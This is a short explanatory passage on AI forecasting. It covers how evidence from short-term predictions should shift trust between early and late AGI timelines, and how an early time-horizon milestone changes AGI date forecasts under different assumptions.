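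So far, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts has not shown whose long-term dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. A result supports the early dates only to the extent that the people who hold them thought it more likely than the others did. For example, if the early group gave an AI test score a 30% chance, the later group gave it 20%, and the score was reached, someone who began undecided between the two groups should now give the early group a 60% chance of being right.

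When AI reaches a milestone earlier than forecast, how much sooner to expect AGI depends on how long the remaining steps are assumed to take. Suppose a LEAP expert predicted in spring 2026 that the horizon would reach eight hours in mid-2030 and that AGI would arrive in 2050, but the horizon reaches eight hours in February 2027. If the expert still expects the later steps to take as long as first predicted, the AGI forecast moves about three years earlier, to 2047. If the expert concludes that every step will go five times as fast as expected, as the horizon did, the 24-year wait from spring 2026 shrinks to about five years, and the forecast moves to 2031. Results on METR's software tasks can't show which assumption is right, because the remaining steps include kinds of work that those tasks leave out.
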